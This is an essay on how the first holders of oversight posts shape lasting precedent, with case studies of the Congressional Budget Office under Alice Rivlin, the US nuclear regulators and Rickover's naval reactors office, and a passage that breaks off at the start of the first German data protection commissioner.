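# First Officeholders and Lasting Precedent in Technology Oversight: Nuclear Safety, Data Protection, Inspectors General, Privacy Officers and AI

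## What a first officeholder can settle, and how to tell

The holder of an oversight post checks how an organisation uses a power that others have reason to worry about, such as running a reactor, spending public money or keeping files on citizens. Four kinds of oversight post have histories long enough to study. Nuclear safety commissioners license and inspect nuclear plants. Data protection commissioners supervise how governments and companies handle personal data, while data protection officers monitor a single organisation from inside it. Inspectors general audit and investigate US government agencies from within. Chief privacy officers answer for privacy in a company or an agency, usually with fewer legal safeguards. Since 2023 governments and AI companies have created similar posts for artificial intelligence.

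A first officeholder is the first person, or first group of commissioners, to hold a new oversight post. Histories of these offices often credit first holders with setting precedents, meaning ways of using the office that successors follow although the law does not require it. Some deserve the credit, but it is easy to give because every office that lasts had a first holder.

Laws that create oversight posts usually fix who appoints the holder, how long the term runs and what the duties are. They seldom settle whom the holder should tell first about a bad finding, what kind of people to hire, what to publish, or how often to confront the organisation that houses the office. Drafters cannot foresee most of these questions, and vague wording lets legislators who disagree vote for the same bill. The first holder has to answer them quickly, often while still setting up the office.

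The founding of the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates for Congress what proposed laws would cost, is a well-documented example. CBO supervises no technology, but its founding law, as is usual, specified some matters and left others open. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Budget Act of 1974* (1975), the Act gave the director a four-year term and a duty to hire without regard to party. Alice Rivlin, the first director, counted 18 specific tasks in the law when she testified at the hearing printed as the Senate Budget Committee's *Congressional Budget Office Oversight* (1975). Yet in a speech forty years after her appointment, published as Brookings' *40th Anniversary of the Congressional Budget Office*, she recalled that the Act contained nothing about the office's size or organisation. She and a few colleagues hired people, drew organisation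 charts and wrote job descriptions all at once. The director could also use her judgement within a fixed deadline. The Act required an annual report by 1 April, but Rivlin thought that too late to help the budget committees and planned to publish by mid-February.

### Why early choices last

Organisation scholars use the word imprinting for the lasting effect on an organisation of the people and conditions present at its founding. The idea goes back to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who in 1965 tried to explain why organisations founded in the same period go on resembling one another. According to *Historicizing Imprinting*, he hypothesised that some founding traits outlast growth, new markets and changes in management. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik gave a tighter definition in 2013, which the conference abstract *Imprinting Effects of Entrepreneurs in Family Owned Firms* quotes.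 Under their definition, an entity takes on features of its environment during a brief period of susceptibility and keeps them even after the environment has changed considerably.

Founding is only one such period. Marquis (2019), in *Theorizing Historical Processes*, also lists key transitions, such as when a company goes public or changes its main business. An oversight office may therefore be open to lasting influence again after a scandal or a new statute, and a fifth or sixth holder may shape it as much as the first did. Founders can also leave before their ideas are established. *Imprinting beyond the founding phase* (De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips) follows a social venture whose entrepreneurs left soon after starting it. The first holder of a public office is ordinarily in a similar position, serving a term and then leaving.

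Path dependence is one explanation for why imprinting lasts. The political scientist Paul Pierson brought the argument from economics into the study of politics. People learn an arrangement, invest in it and fit their own work around it, so switching gets harder every year, even if another arrangement would have served equally well at the start. Once committee staff plan their spring around a report that arrives in February, for example, moving it to April disrupts their plans.

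Daniel Carpenter, another political scientist, argued from the history of US agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration that an agency's power rests partly on its reputation, meaning what outsiders believe about its competence and character. Rudolph Penner, who directed CBO from 1983 to 1987, described building such support deliberately. CBO's forecasts contradicted the Reagan administration's and the office had nobody to back it up, so Penner cultivated the press and academic economists, according to Government Executive's *How the Congressional Budget Office Won Over Lawmakers* (2015).

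Penner also refused advice to dismiss the staff he had inherited. Recruitment passes on habits because the first officeholder picks the first employees, who then train later ones and help to choose them. Congressional Budget Office (1990), an official profile of the agency, reports that its senior managers had served an average of about ten years in 1989. A manager with ten years' service had by then worked under three directors.

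Codification writes an existing practice into a law, executive order or binding rule. Unlike the other mechanisms, it takes the choice away from successors. CBO had developed its own baseline, a method for projecting the budget on the assumption that policy stays the same, and Congress wrote most of that method into the Balanced Budget Act of 1985. By 1990 the Budget Act also required the annual report by 15 February, close to the date Rivlin had chosen. From then on, a director who published in February was obeying the law, so the timing was no longer evidence of a precedent.

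### Rival explanations

A practice can last for reasons that have little to do with who came first. The statute may have left no real choice, so any competent officeholder would have done the same. A powerful patron, such as a committee chairman, may have protected the practice from people who wanted to end it. A scandal or an accident may have decided what the office would be like before anyone led it. Selection is harder to spot. Legislators who want a cautious office tend to appoint a cautious person, so the caution that follows comes from their plan as much as from the appointee.

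Drawing conclusions only from offices that lasted also introduces survivorship bias. Suppose that twenty offices open, energetic people lead ten of them, and half of each group survives. A historian who looks only at the survivors will find five energetic founders and may conclude that energy kept those offices alive, though it made no difference. This mistake is easy to make because few histories cover closed offices, which have no staff to write them or anniversaries to mark.

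Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 for advice on science and technology, and closed it in 1995. In a speech at a CBO anniversary, Rivlin, CBO's first director, pointed out that the closed office had had an able director, a well-qualified staff, a wide readership and support from both parties. People usually give much the same list to explain CBO's success. Rivlin argued instead that Congress cannot exercise its constitutional power over spending without independent estimates, while it can manage, badly, without scientific advice. She had more to gain than anyone from crediting the first director, yet she attributed CBO's survival mostly to demand for its work.

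### The four checks

Four checks help to separate a real precedent from a practice that would have existed anyway.

1. Did the law leave the choice open? If the statute dictated the practice, the first holder only complied with it.
2. Did a comparable office choose differently? If every such office does the same thing, the nature of the work is a likelier cause than the person.
3. Did successors keep it? The answer counts for more when the successors came from another party or had a different temperament.
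4. Did it survive opposition? A habit that nobody minded may have lasted through indifference.

None of the checks accounts for selection. A cautious person whom legislators chose for that caution can pass all four, so the circumstances of the appointment need to be examined separately.

### An example: Alice Rivlin and the rule against recommendations

Congress created CBO in 1974, after President Nixon refused to spend money it had appropriated. Rivlin, an economist from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, took office on 24 February 1975 and served until 1983. Under her, CBO estimated the cost and probable effects of policies and set out alternatives, but did not tell Congress which to choose. In *Testimony on oversight of the Congressional Budget Office*, Rivlin (2018) called her insistence on making no recommendations her most important contribution to the office's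 nonpartisan credibility.

The 1974 Act left open whether the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) could give policy advice. It required nonpartisan hiring, and the leaders of the two chambers had to choose the director without regard to party, but an office can hire neutrally and still give advice. CBO's 1990 profile says that the Act's general wording gave Rivlin "wide latitude". On 12 December 1975, less than ten months after her appointment, House and Senate negotiators on a spending bill declared that neither CBO nor its employees should initiate policy recommendations or take positions on them. Their statement is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *HR10647 First Supplemental Appropriations Act for 1976* (1975). The negotiators also capped the staff at 193, although Rivlin had asked for 259.

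The order of events therefore matters, but the records establish only part of it. At the Senate Budget Committee hearing on 6 October, two months before the instruction, Rivlin described CBO's job as showing Congress its choices and their consequences. Edmund Muskie, the committee's Democratic chairman, remarked on how carefully she had stayed neutral in public. Her prepared statement, though, did not flatly rule out recommendations. The clearest early statements in the Congressional Budget Office's *Alice M. Rivlin, CBO's Founding Director* date from 1976, when she testified in May that CBO took no position for or against spending and tax proposals. Rivlin was evidently practising neutrality before the appropriators demanded it, but it is much less clear that she could have done anything else for long.

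Unlike CBO, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, makes recommendations, and California's Legislative Analyst, who advises the state legislature on its budget, routinely takes policy positions. The 1990 profile suggests that the accounting office may have been able to do so because of its size and the long tenure of its head. But the Congressional Research Service, which also works for Congress, appeared to face the same constraint as CBO, so Rivlin had precedents for both approaches.

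There is strong evidence that Rivlin's successors followed her precedent. In *Celebrating 50 Years of Congressional Budget Office*, Swagel (2025), the current director, wrote that nine other directors had continued what Rivlin defined. In *The Role of the Congressional Budget Office in a Modern Congress*, Joyce (2021) told a House committee that directors from both parties had kept up the nonpartisan tradition. The rule has always had an exception for technical matters. CBO has recommended multi-year budgeting and a different way of accounting for federal loans, and most members of Congress have treated such advice as politically neutral.

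CBO angered the White House's allies early on, with its analyses of President Carter's energy plan in 1977 and President Reagan's first budget projections in 1981, and the Reagan administration wanted Rivlin removed. Pete Domenici, a Republican senator on the Budget Committee, acted as a patron and prevented her removal, as the public-policy scholar Philip Joyce recounted in Brookings' *The Congressional Budget Office at 40* (2015). These fights tested the office more than its rule against giving advice, because the anger was about CBO's numbers. Gentler pressure on the rule itself has come from people who want CBO to estimate the benefits of laws as well as their costs. Joyce argued against this in 2021, partly because it would bring CBO close to making recommendations and so endanger the reputation it had built by avoiding them. The case for keeping the rule now rests partly on the years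 already spent keeping it, which is an example of path dependence.

Two of Rivlin's other habits, holding press conferences and appearing on network television, help to distinguish her own influence from that of her circumstances. Cahill, in *Book Review*, called her 1977 briefing on the Carter plan an unusual and audacious move for a congressional official. The negotiators of December 1975 had already warned CBO against promoting itself. After members of Congress rebuked her, she lowered her profile. Later directors have mostly stayed out of public view, though many have talked quietly to journalists.

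She also insisted that CBO work for every committee. The Act gave her some support, since it named all committees among those CBO should help, but the negotiators had described the budget committees as the main clients. By 1990 other committees were commissioning most of CBO's analytic studies. Appropriators supported her rule against recommendations, which lasted, and opposed her public profile, which faded. The wider clientele lasted because those committees found CBO's work useful. This is only one case, but the first director seems to have proposed practices that Congress could accept or refuse, rather than settled them permanently herself.

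### What the evidence can show

Archival records are the best evidence for the order of events, because they were written at the time and for other purposes. Without the December 1975 conference report, the only account of the rule against recommendations would be Rivlin's. Her 2015 speech and 2018 testimony both credit her own decision and leave out the appropriators. Nothing suggests bad faith, as people remember their own reasons better than documents others wrote.

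Interviews are better evidence of motive, and for many offices they are the only source on what the first holder intended. But they often take place long after the events. In a December 2002 interview (Miller Center, 2014), Rivlin described government work she had begun in 1966. Many historians of these offices are former insiders. James Blum, who prepared the paper behind CBO's 1990 profile, was one of Rivlin's first assistant directors. Joyce, who wrote the only book about CBO, worked there from 1991 to 1996 and relied in part on interviews with founders such as Muskie.

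Comparisons of similar offices with different first holders would help most, but they are the rarest kind of evidence, and the existing pairs are poorly matched. CBO and the Office of Technology Assessment served the same Congress in the same decades, but CBO worked on the budget, which Congress has to vote on every year.

Each office has only one first holder, who arrives together with a statute, patrons and often a scandal. With a handful of offices and at least as many possible causes, no method can determine how much of a practice is due to the person. The checks are better at refuting a claim than proving one, for instance by showing that the law required the practice or that the next holder dropped it. Rivlin's appointment is about as close to an experiment as this history offers. The House and the Senate chose different candidates and were deadlocked for months, until a scandal ended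 the career of Wilbur Mills, a powerful House committee chairman, and allowed a compromise on Rivlin, the Senate's choice. Chance played a large part, which weakens the idea that Congress simply picked a person to fit its plan. But the House's candidate never ran the office, so nobody knows whether that person would also have kept quiet about policy.

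## The first nuclear safety regulators, from 1947

The United States has had two nuclear regulators, so there are two sets of first officeholders to compare. Congress created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the country's nuclear programme. In 1974 Congress split up the AEC and gave the regulation of nuclear plants to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's safety staff and most of its rules.

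At first the AEC had no private reactors to regulate, because the government owned them all. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technology to industry and left the AEC to make weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards (Walker and Wellock 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*). Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, had considered giving promotion and regulation to separate agencies. They decided against it because few people understood reactors and two agencies would have competed to hire them. Inside the AEC, many officials worried more about too much regulation than too little. Willard Libby, a chemist and commissioner, warned in 1955 that unnecessary rules might kill the new industry at birth.

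### Edward Teller's committee

In June 1947 the AEC set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee, a part-time group of experts, to judge the hazards of the government's own reactors. The physicist Edward Teller chaired it for six years. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) reports that his friends jokingly called it the "Committee for Reactor Prevention" and said he worked in the AEC's "Brake Department". No statute mentioned the committee, so its members could largely choose their own methods. But the AEC limited the committee to advising on hazards, and the commissioners themselves decided how much safety to trade for progress.

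Nobody on the committee had much experience with reactors. Makers of cars and aircraft had learned partly from accidents, but Teller thought this intolerable for reactors, where one accident could endanger a whole city. He therefore asked the designers of each reactor to describe the worst accident they could imagine and show how their safety equipment would prevent it. The committee then looked for worse accidents, and if it found a plausible one that the designers had missed, it judged their analysis inadequate. One original member, an engineer, objected that safeguards should rest on experience, not theory. He resigned after the first meeting, citing other duties, and the committee went ahead.

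By 1951 the AEC required a written hazards report on every planned reactor, covering the site, the operating plan and the damage to expect if something failed. Engineers came to call the imagined failure the "maximum credible accident". *Part II* (Wellock, 2014) describes how the AEC applied the method to the first civilian reactor, at North Carolina State College. The college needed a decision before it could commit its money, but its design was incomplete. The AEC approved the project conditionally, then withheld the uranium fuel until the college had answered the remaining safety questions. The reactor started in September 1953.

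Wellock treats what the AEC did in North Carolina as a forerunner of the later licensing system, under which a company first obtained a permit to build a plant and then, years later, a licence to run it. Mazuzan and Walker trace the two steps in the 1954 Act to the Federal Communications Act of 1934 instead. Both may have influenced the 1954 Act, but once Congress had written the two steps into law, later regulators had to follow them regardless of the AEC's earlier practice.

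Another of the committee's inventions did not last. In 1948 it devised a rule for how far people should live from a reactor. If *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts and *R* is the radius in miles of the area to keep clear, then

*R* = 0.01 × √*P*

The committee assumed that half of the radioactive material produced by fission escaped in a cloud, and that a person at the edge of the area would receive 300 roentgens, an extremely severe dose. For a reactor producing 10 megawatts of heat, *P* is 10,000, its square root is 100 and the radius is one mile. A power station that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, so the rule gives a radius of about 17 miles.

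Utilities disliked the distance rule because they wanted plants close to their customers, to save on transmission lines. General Electric's engineers showed a way around it when they enclosed a reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel shell. Most later designers relied on such containment, and the AEC judged sites case by case. Both of the committee's ideas were cautious, but imagining the worst accident was much easier for industry to accept, because a company could respond with better engineering instead of having to build somewhere else.

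### The Fermi reactor and the withheld report

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was to be a fast breeder, which produces more fuel than it consumes, and engineers understood this type much less well than water-cooled reactors. By then the AEC had merged Teller's group with another panel to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, chaired by the chemist C. Rogers McCullough. On 6 June the committee told the AEC in an internal report that too little was known to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public.

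Congress learned of the report almost by accident. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, wanted to persuade a House committee that private industry was making progress, so he told it that he would attend the reactor's ground-breaking on 8 August. The AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The day after Strauss's testimony, Thomas Murray, another commissioner, disclosed the advisers' conclusions while arguing for more research money. The Joint Committee then asked for the full report.

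In Mazuzan and Walker's account of the AEC's discussion on 11 July, officials thought hard about what their successors would have to do. Kenneth Fields, the general manager, warned that handing over the report might create a precedent and damage the agency's regulatory work. Harold Price, the lawyer who ran licensing, said that such papers ought to be privileged because advisers and staff often argued until they had settled their differences, so one report on its own would mislead. The commissioners offered the Joint Committee a copy on the understanding that it would stay confidential, and the committee sent it back. The commissioners refused to give Michigan's governor a copy. Strauss later read a statement into the minutes saying that Murray's disclosure should not be treated as a precedent.

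On 1 August the commissioners approved a construction permit by three votes to one. The company had promised more tests, and it would still need a separate licence to operate the plant. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit with so much unresolved, but said waiting might delay an important programme. Murray asked McCullough whether the advisers had changed their minds. McCullough said he had not, and Murray voted no. Murray asked for the press release to mention the split vote, but his colleagues declined.

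The advisers and the agency disagreed less than it appeared from outside. McCullough wrote to his committee a week later that the AEC had not, in his view, gone against their advice, because it had tied the reactor to a programme of research. The secrecy probably did the AEC more harm than the decision. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked coolant flow in the Fermi reactor and some of its fuel melted, but the containment held.

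Clinton Anderson, the senator who chaired the Joint Committee, had his staff study whether to split the AEC. They advised against it, again because qualified people were scarce. Anderson instead proposed to establish the safety committee by statute, publish its reports on licence applications and require a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC objected that publication would make advisers less candid and that hearings would cause delay.

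Anderson got the proposals passed by attaching them to a bill that the AEC badly wanted. Private insurers would cover a reactor accident only up to $60 million, and the bill added $500 million of government coverage. A General Electric executive had told Congress that without such a law the company would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois. The AEC accepted Anderson's amendments, and President Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957.

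Chet Holifield, a congressman from California, tried to go further with an amendment barring the AEC from licensing any reactor that the committee opposed, but the House rejected it. The advisers could therefore advise publicly but not veto a license, and they have the same status today.

### The commission of January 1975

The AEC never fully recovered the trust it lost over Fermi. By 1971 it was also fighting critics over emergency cooling systems, radiation limits and the heat that plants discharged into rivers. That year a federal court rebuked it for neglecting a new environmental law. James Schlesinger, who became chairman soon afterwards, decided not to appeal and told industry executives that the AEC would now act as a referee. Walker and Wellock call this a sharp break with the agency's history but judge that his efforts had mixed results. A later officeholder could therefore at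 least try to change the direction of an agency that was already 25 years old.

Supporters of the 1974 split had different aims. Critics had long complained that one agency could not both promote and regulate an industry, while President Nixon, facing an oil embargo, hoped a separate agency would license plants faster. The new commissioners therefore took office with a clear legal duty to regulate but conflicting political expectations about how quickly to do it.

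The NRC opened on 19 January 1975 under five commissioners. The law allowed no more than three members from one party, and President Ford named two Republicans, a Democrat and two independents. *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026) reviews their careers. William Anders, the chairman, had been an astronaut and then an AEC commissioner. Edward Mason and Victor Gilinsky also had technical backgrounds and AEC experience. Marcus Rowden was an AEC lawyer. Only Richard Kennedy, who had spent 30 years in the Army, came from outside the AEC. Anders and Mason resigned before their terms ended, and Rowden left when his expired in 1977.

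These commissioners kept the staff they inherited. The law moved the AEC's regulatory staff into the new agency, and the safety committee also transferred intact, according to the NRC's *ACRS History*. Hiring a new staff would have been difficult, since most people who knew how to review a reactor had learned at the AEC or in the industry. But officials responsible for promoting nuclear power could no longer overrule the regulators on safety. Walker and Wellock regard that as the main difference, and otherwise describe an agency doing the same licensing and rule-writing as before.

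Two months after the NRC opened, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lit candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. It showed that backup systems, the usual way of making plants safe, could fail along with the main equipment because the cables for both could burn together. According to the NRC's timeline of its first fifty years, the fire led to a series of new fire protection rules. The NRC did not issue its detailed fire rule for existing plants until 1980.

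The commissioners also inherited the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the likelihood of a severe accident. The AEC had commissioned it in 1972 from Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rasmussen's team broke possible accidents into chains of separate failures and estimated the probability of each. The NRC published the final version in October 1975, with a summary concluding that nuclear power was far less risky than fires, dam failures or air crashes. Critics argued that the study had missed many routes to an accident and that its data did not support the summary's comparisons. In January 1979 the NRC, by then under different leadership, withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

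The method outlasted the endorsement. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using such calculations throughout its work, and it now uses them in writing many of its rules. The early commissioners deserve some credit for publishing the study, but the AEC had chosen its method and author. The commissioners themselves contributed the confident summary, which their successors disowned.

Early in 1976 Robert Pollard, an NRC engineer who managed safety reviews for several plants, resigned publicly and accused the agency of ignoring known hazards. The NRC developed an open-door policy that let employees take concerns directly to the commissioners. An inspector used it in 1979, and the next investigation described the results.

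In 1978 the NRC began stationing resident inspectors at power plants instead of relying on visits by regional office staff. Of the original five commissioners, only Gilinsky and Kennedy were still in office.

### What the Three Mile Island inquiry found

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from one of its reactors. The instrument readings were confusing, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, although very little radioactive material left the site. President Carter appointed an inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician who was president of Dartmouth College. Its members presented their report on 31 October at a joint congressional hearing, which the U.S. Congress printed as *Report of the President's Commission on the Three Mile Island Accident* (1979).

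The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny commission, concluded that the NRC was so absorbed in licensing plants that it had not put overall safety first. One serving NRC commissioner told it that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". People had made the same complaint about the AEC, and it persisted four years after the split that created the NRC.

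Staff could label a safety problem "generic" if it affected several plants, and then license each plant without solving it. In 1976 the advisory committee asked for further study of possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before the Three Mile Island reactor began commercial operation. The staff classed the request as generic, and the reactor received its licence two years later with the question unresolved. The committee's advice had been public since 1957, but nobody had to act on it. The committee's members were part-time and had few staff of their own to follow it up.

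The two-step licensing system had a similar weakness. Companies did not need a complete design to obtain a construction permit, so the full safety review came only when the plant was nearly finished. By then the companies had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Kemeny commission thought this could make regulators reluctant to order major changes.

Resident inspectors were still new, and the older methods of inspection drew sharp criticism. Shortly before the accident, the principal inspector for the damaged reactor had completed an inspection by reading the company's records and interviewing its employees, without examining any equipment.

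The Kemeny commission also described how one inspector used the open-door policy. In 1978 he noticed that operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had shut off emergency cooling during an incident the previous September, much as operators at Three Mile Island later did. He raised the matter inside the agency for about five months without success, then went directly to two commissioners. They met him one week before the Three Mile Island accident and thought the matter deserved further investigation. The commissioners listened, but after the months he had spent going through ordinary channels, it was too late for a warning to help.

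Teller's method may have contributed to the failure as well. After three decades of concentrating on the worst plausible accident, regulators had come to focus on the sudden break of a large pipe. Applicants had to show that a plant could survive the failure of any single component, but not several unrelated failures at once. The accident began with a small valve, and human error made it far worse. The Reactor Safety Study had already calculated that small leaks and operator mistakes contributed more to the danger than large breaks did, but the NRC had made little use of that result. The link to Teller's method is an inference, as the Kemeny commission did not trace the problem back to 1947, but it suggests that a long-lasting precedent can still mislead the regulators who follow it.

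The inquiry criticized management most harshly. The commissioners had isolated themselves from licensing and from running their own agency, and personally decided only about a quarter of licensing cases. The President's Commission called above all for a change of attitudes at the NRC. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator in the executive branch.

Carter kept the commission but removed Joseph Hendrie as its chairman in December 1979. Carter's Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980 strengthened the chairman's control over daily administration and put the chairman in charge during emergencies. The full commission kept the power to set policy, make rules and decide cases. The NRC also decided to post at least two resident inspectors at each site, set stricter requirements for training operators and created an office to study incidents at working plants.

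The NRC therefore took much of its practice before the accident from the AEC, and the accident prompted much of what it did later. The first commissioners served too briefly to leave an obvious mark. It is less clear whether a more forceful group would have done better, because the commissioners depended on staff who had learned to regulate under the AEC.

### Hyman Rickover's office

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, had much longer to settle how his office worked. He led the programme from the late 1940s until January 1982, and from early on he ran both the Navy's reactor office and the corresponding branch of the AEC. He could order equipment as a naval officer and approve it as a civilian AEC official. If combining promotion with regulation always weakened oversight, oversight in his office should have been clearly weak.

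Rickover, by contrast, was notorious for strictness. He personally interviewed officers before admitting them to the programme and rejected many. Long before the NRC had resident inspectors, he stationed representatives at shipyards and laboratories who reported directly to him. His office was responsible for a reactor from design to disposal, so it could not pass a problem to another agency.

Rickover's allies in Congress made this possible. The Navy twice passed him over for promotion, which would normally have ended his career, but they intervened and he became an admiral in 1953. They protected him for decades afterward. The comparison with the NRC is limited because Rickover supervised a single customer, which took his orders, and he never had to hold public hearings or persuade private companies to invest.

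The Reagan administration retired Rickover at age 82. On 1 February 1982 President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which codified the arrangement Rickover had built. The director would oversee every technical aspect of naval reactors, including their safety, and would have direct access to both the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy. The director would serve an eight-year term, which could be ended early only if both secretaries agreed. In 1984 Congress provided that the order would stay in force until a later law changed it.

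The eight-year term is a compromise, longer than most officials serve but much shorter than Rickover's three decades. In 1985 the Secretary of the Navy censured Rickover for accepting gifts from a submarine builder. The censure hurt his reputation, but the office kept its structure. Congress had by then protected the independence of the technical director, and that protection no longer depended on anyone's opinion of Rickover.

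His programme has also influenced the NRC through the people it trained. By Geiger's count, 17 per cent of all NRC commissioners had experience in naval nuclear propulsion before they joined. Three of the five commissioners serving in 2026 had such experience.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

For fifty years no president dismissed a sitting NRC commissioner. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had been chairman until January and had stayed on as a commissioner. Three weeks earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14300, which ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with nine months to propose the new rules and 18 months to complete them. Another commissioner, Annie Caputo, resigned in July. By August the NRC had three members, the minimum it needs to make decisions.

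Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency also lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff in 2025. Those who left included the general counsel, the executive director for operations and many of the most senior technical experts. Imprinting depends partly on experienced employees teaching new ones, and these were the people best placed to do so.

The president appointed two new commissioners in December, Ho Nieh and Douglas Weaver, and made Nieh chairman in January 2026. Nieh had worked at the NRC for more than 20 years and was the first former resident inspector to sit on the commission. He had also been a vice president at Southern Nuclear, which operates reactors. In a 2026 speech he said that the NRC would "not be an impediment to nuclear deployment". The new commission finished a licensing framework for advanced reactors 21 months ahead of its statutory deadline and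 issued more than 20 draft rules, including one that reconsiders the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable.

Nieh's remark resembles Libby's warning of 1955, but the change did not begin with Trump. Congress passed laws in 2019 and 2024 requiring the NRC to modernise its licensing, and the second, which President Biden signed, directed it to facilitate the use of nuclear technology. In its current mission statement, the NRC describes "enabling" nuclear energy as a means of protecting the public. Nieh maintains that enabling means matching rules to actual risks, without shortcuts or compromises on safety. Critics see a drift back towards the AEC's double role, and the new rules have not been in use long enough to show whether the critics are right.

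Hanson said that the president had removed him without cause and contrary to law. The 1974 Act allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. Such protection rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 case in which the Supreme Court held that President Roosevelt could not dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission over policy differences. The Court reasoned that Congress could protect the commission's members because the commission's work resembled that of a legislature or a court.

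*Trump v. Slaughter* concerned the same agency. In March 2025 the president dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic trade commissioner, without claiming any of the permitted grounds. His lawyers argued that the Constitution gives the president all executive power, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. They said a modern commission plainly does, because it writes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court. Slaughter's side answered that the Constitution contains no general rule on dismissals, that Congress had created protected commissions for well over a century, and that the Court had upheld them unanimously in 1935.

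On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president, ending removal protection for the heads of most independent agencies. In an order the year before, the Court had described the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as a special case with its own history. The NRC has no similar claim to an exception, since it writes rules, inspects plants and fines their owners. Hanson's dismissal came a year before the ruling. Presidents had also removed groups of inspectors general in 1981 and 2025, but under a law that required only notice and reasons.

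Former NRC chairs have defended the agency's independence as a safety matter. Allison Macfarlane, who led it under President Obama, argued in 2025 that exposing a regulator to political and industry influence raises the risk of an accident. The Fermi case supports that concern, because Vance openly weighed unresolved hazards against the needs of a favoured programme. A commissioner who can lose the job for delaying a reactor has more reason to do the same.

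Others have argued that the NRC was never fully independent. Presidents always chose the chairman, and Geiger counts four cases in which a new president from another party replaced a chairman who then stayed on as a commissioner. When Reagan did so in 1981, observers linked it to the slow pace of licensing after Three Mile Island. Many saw Obama's replacement of the chairman in 2009 as part of his effort to stop a planned nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The commission has also become more political. Since 1996, 14 of 20 new commissioners have had a background in federal politics, compared with roughly one in five in the early decades. Eight of the ten commissioners who left from 2010 onwards did so before their terms ended.

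It is hard to argue that protection from removal was enough to make the NRC put safety first, because the Kemeny commission criticized the agency at a time when no president could dismiss NRC commissioners for their decisions. It is still unclear whether a regulator can put safety first without that protection, since the present commission has not yet had to refuse a reactor that the White House wanted.

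### Applying the four checks

The table applies the four checks to the practices that are easiest to credit to the first nuclear regulators.

| Practice | Did the law leave the choice open? | Did a comparable office choose differently? | Did successors keep it? | Did it survive opposition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking designers for the worst plausible accident (1947) | Yes | Yes, British experts moved towards probabilities in the 1960s | Yes, with additions after 1979 | Yes |
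| Publishing the safety committee's reports (1957) | No, Congress required it | Yes, the AEC had kept them secret | Yes | Yes, from the AEC |
| Licensing plants with general safety questions unresolved | Yes | Yes, Rickover's office | Only partly after 1979 | No |
| Posting resident inspectors at plants (1978) | Yes | Yes, the AEC relied on visits | Yes, and expanded it | Little evidence of a serious test |
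| Running naval reactors through one strong technical director | Yes, until 1982 | Yes, the NRC's five commissioners | Yes | Yes |
| Never dismissing a commissioner (from 1975) | No, the law restricted it | Not a useful comparison | Yes, until 2025 | No |

Teller's method and Rickover's office are the strongest examples of lasting precedent. Both men had years to establish their approach, and Teller's six years were longer than Anders and Mason served together. The British comparison supports the case for Teller's influence because it shows that nuclear engineering did not force every country to rely on a single worst case. The evidence for both men is a little weaker because the AEC and the Navy's allies in Congress may have backed them expecting strictness.

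The NRC's first commissioners do poorly on the same checks. Their agency's characteristic habits before 1979 came mostly from the AEC, and resident inspection began after three of them had left. Their chief distinction is that no president dismissed any of them or their successors for half a century, but this was largely because presidents were complying with a statute. The record ended when that legal protection was already failing.

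The law did let presidents pick a new chairman at any time. Carter let Rowden, whom Ford had made chairman, finish his term in 1977. Reagan did not follow that example four years later. Obama replaced the sitting chairman soon after taking office in 2009, and Trump did so at the start of each of his terms.

In 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to cut the safety committee's staff and functions to the minimum required by statute, and to limit the committee's licensing reviews to new or notable questions. An order could not abolish the committee, because Anderson had put it into law in 1957, but any work it did by custom beyond the legal minimum could be cut.

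## The first data protection commissioners, from 1971

Unlike nuclear regulators, who could stop a reactor by withholding its licence, the first data protection commissioner had no power to stop anything. The German state of Hesse created the post in October 1970, in the world's first data protection law, after deciding to link the computers of its state and local authorities. Until then officials had kept citizens' basic details in well over a hundred separate card indexes. The duplication was wasteful, but it gave people some protection because no single office could see everything.

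Under the law, Hesse's parliament, the Landtag, elected the commissioner on the government's proposal for the parliamentary term. Nobody could give the commissioner instructions, and only conduct that would justify dismissing a civil servant could end the term early. The commissioner could demand information from state and local agencies, hear complaints from anyone and suggest improvements, but could not order an agency to do anything. The commissioner had to report to the Landtag and the state premier by 31 March each year, and the government had to reply. The commissioner also had to monitor whether computers were shifting power from parliament to government.

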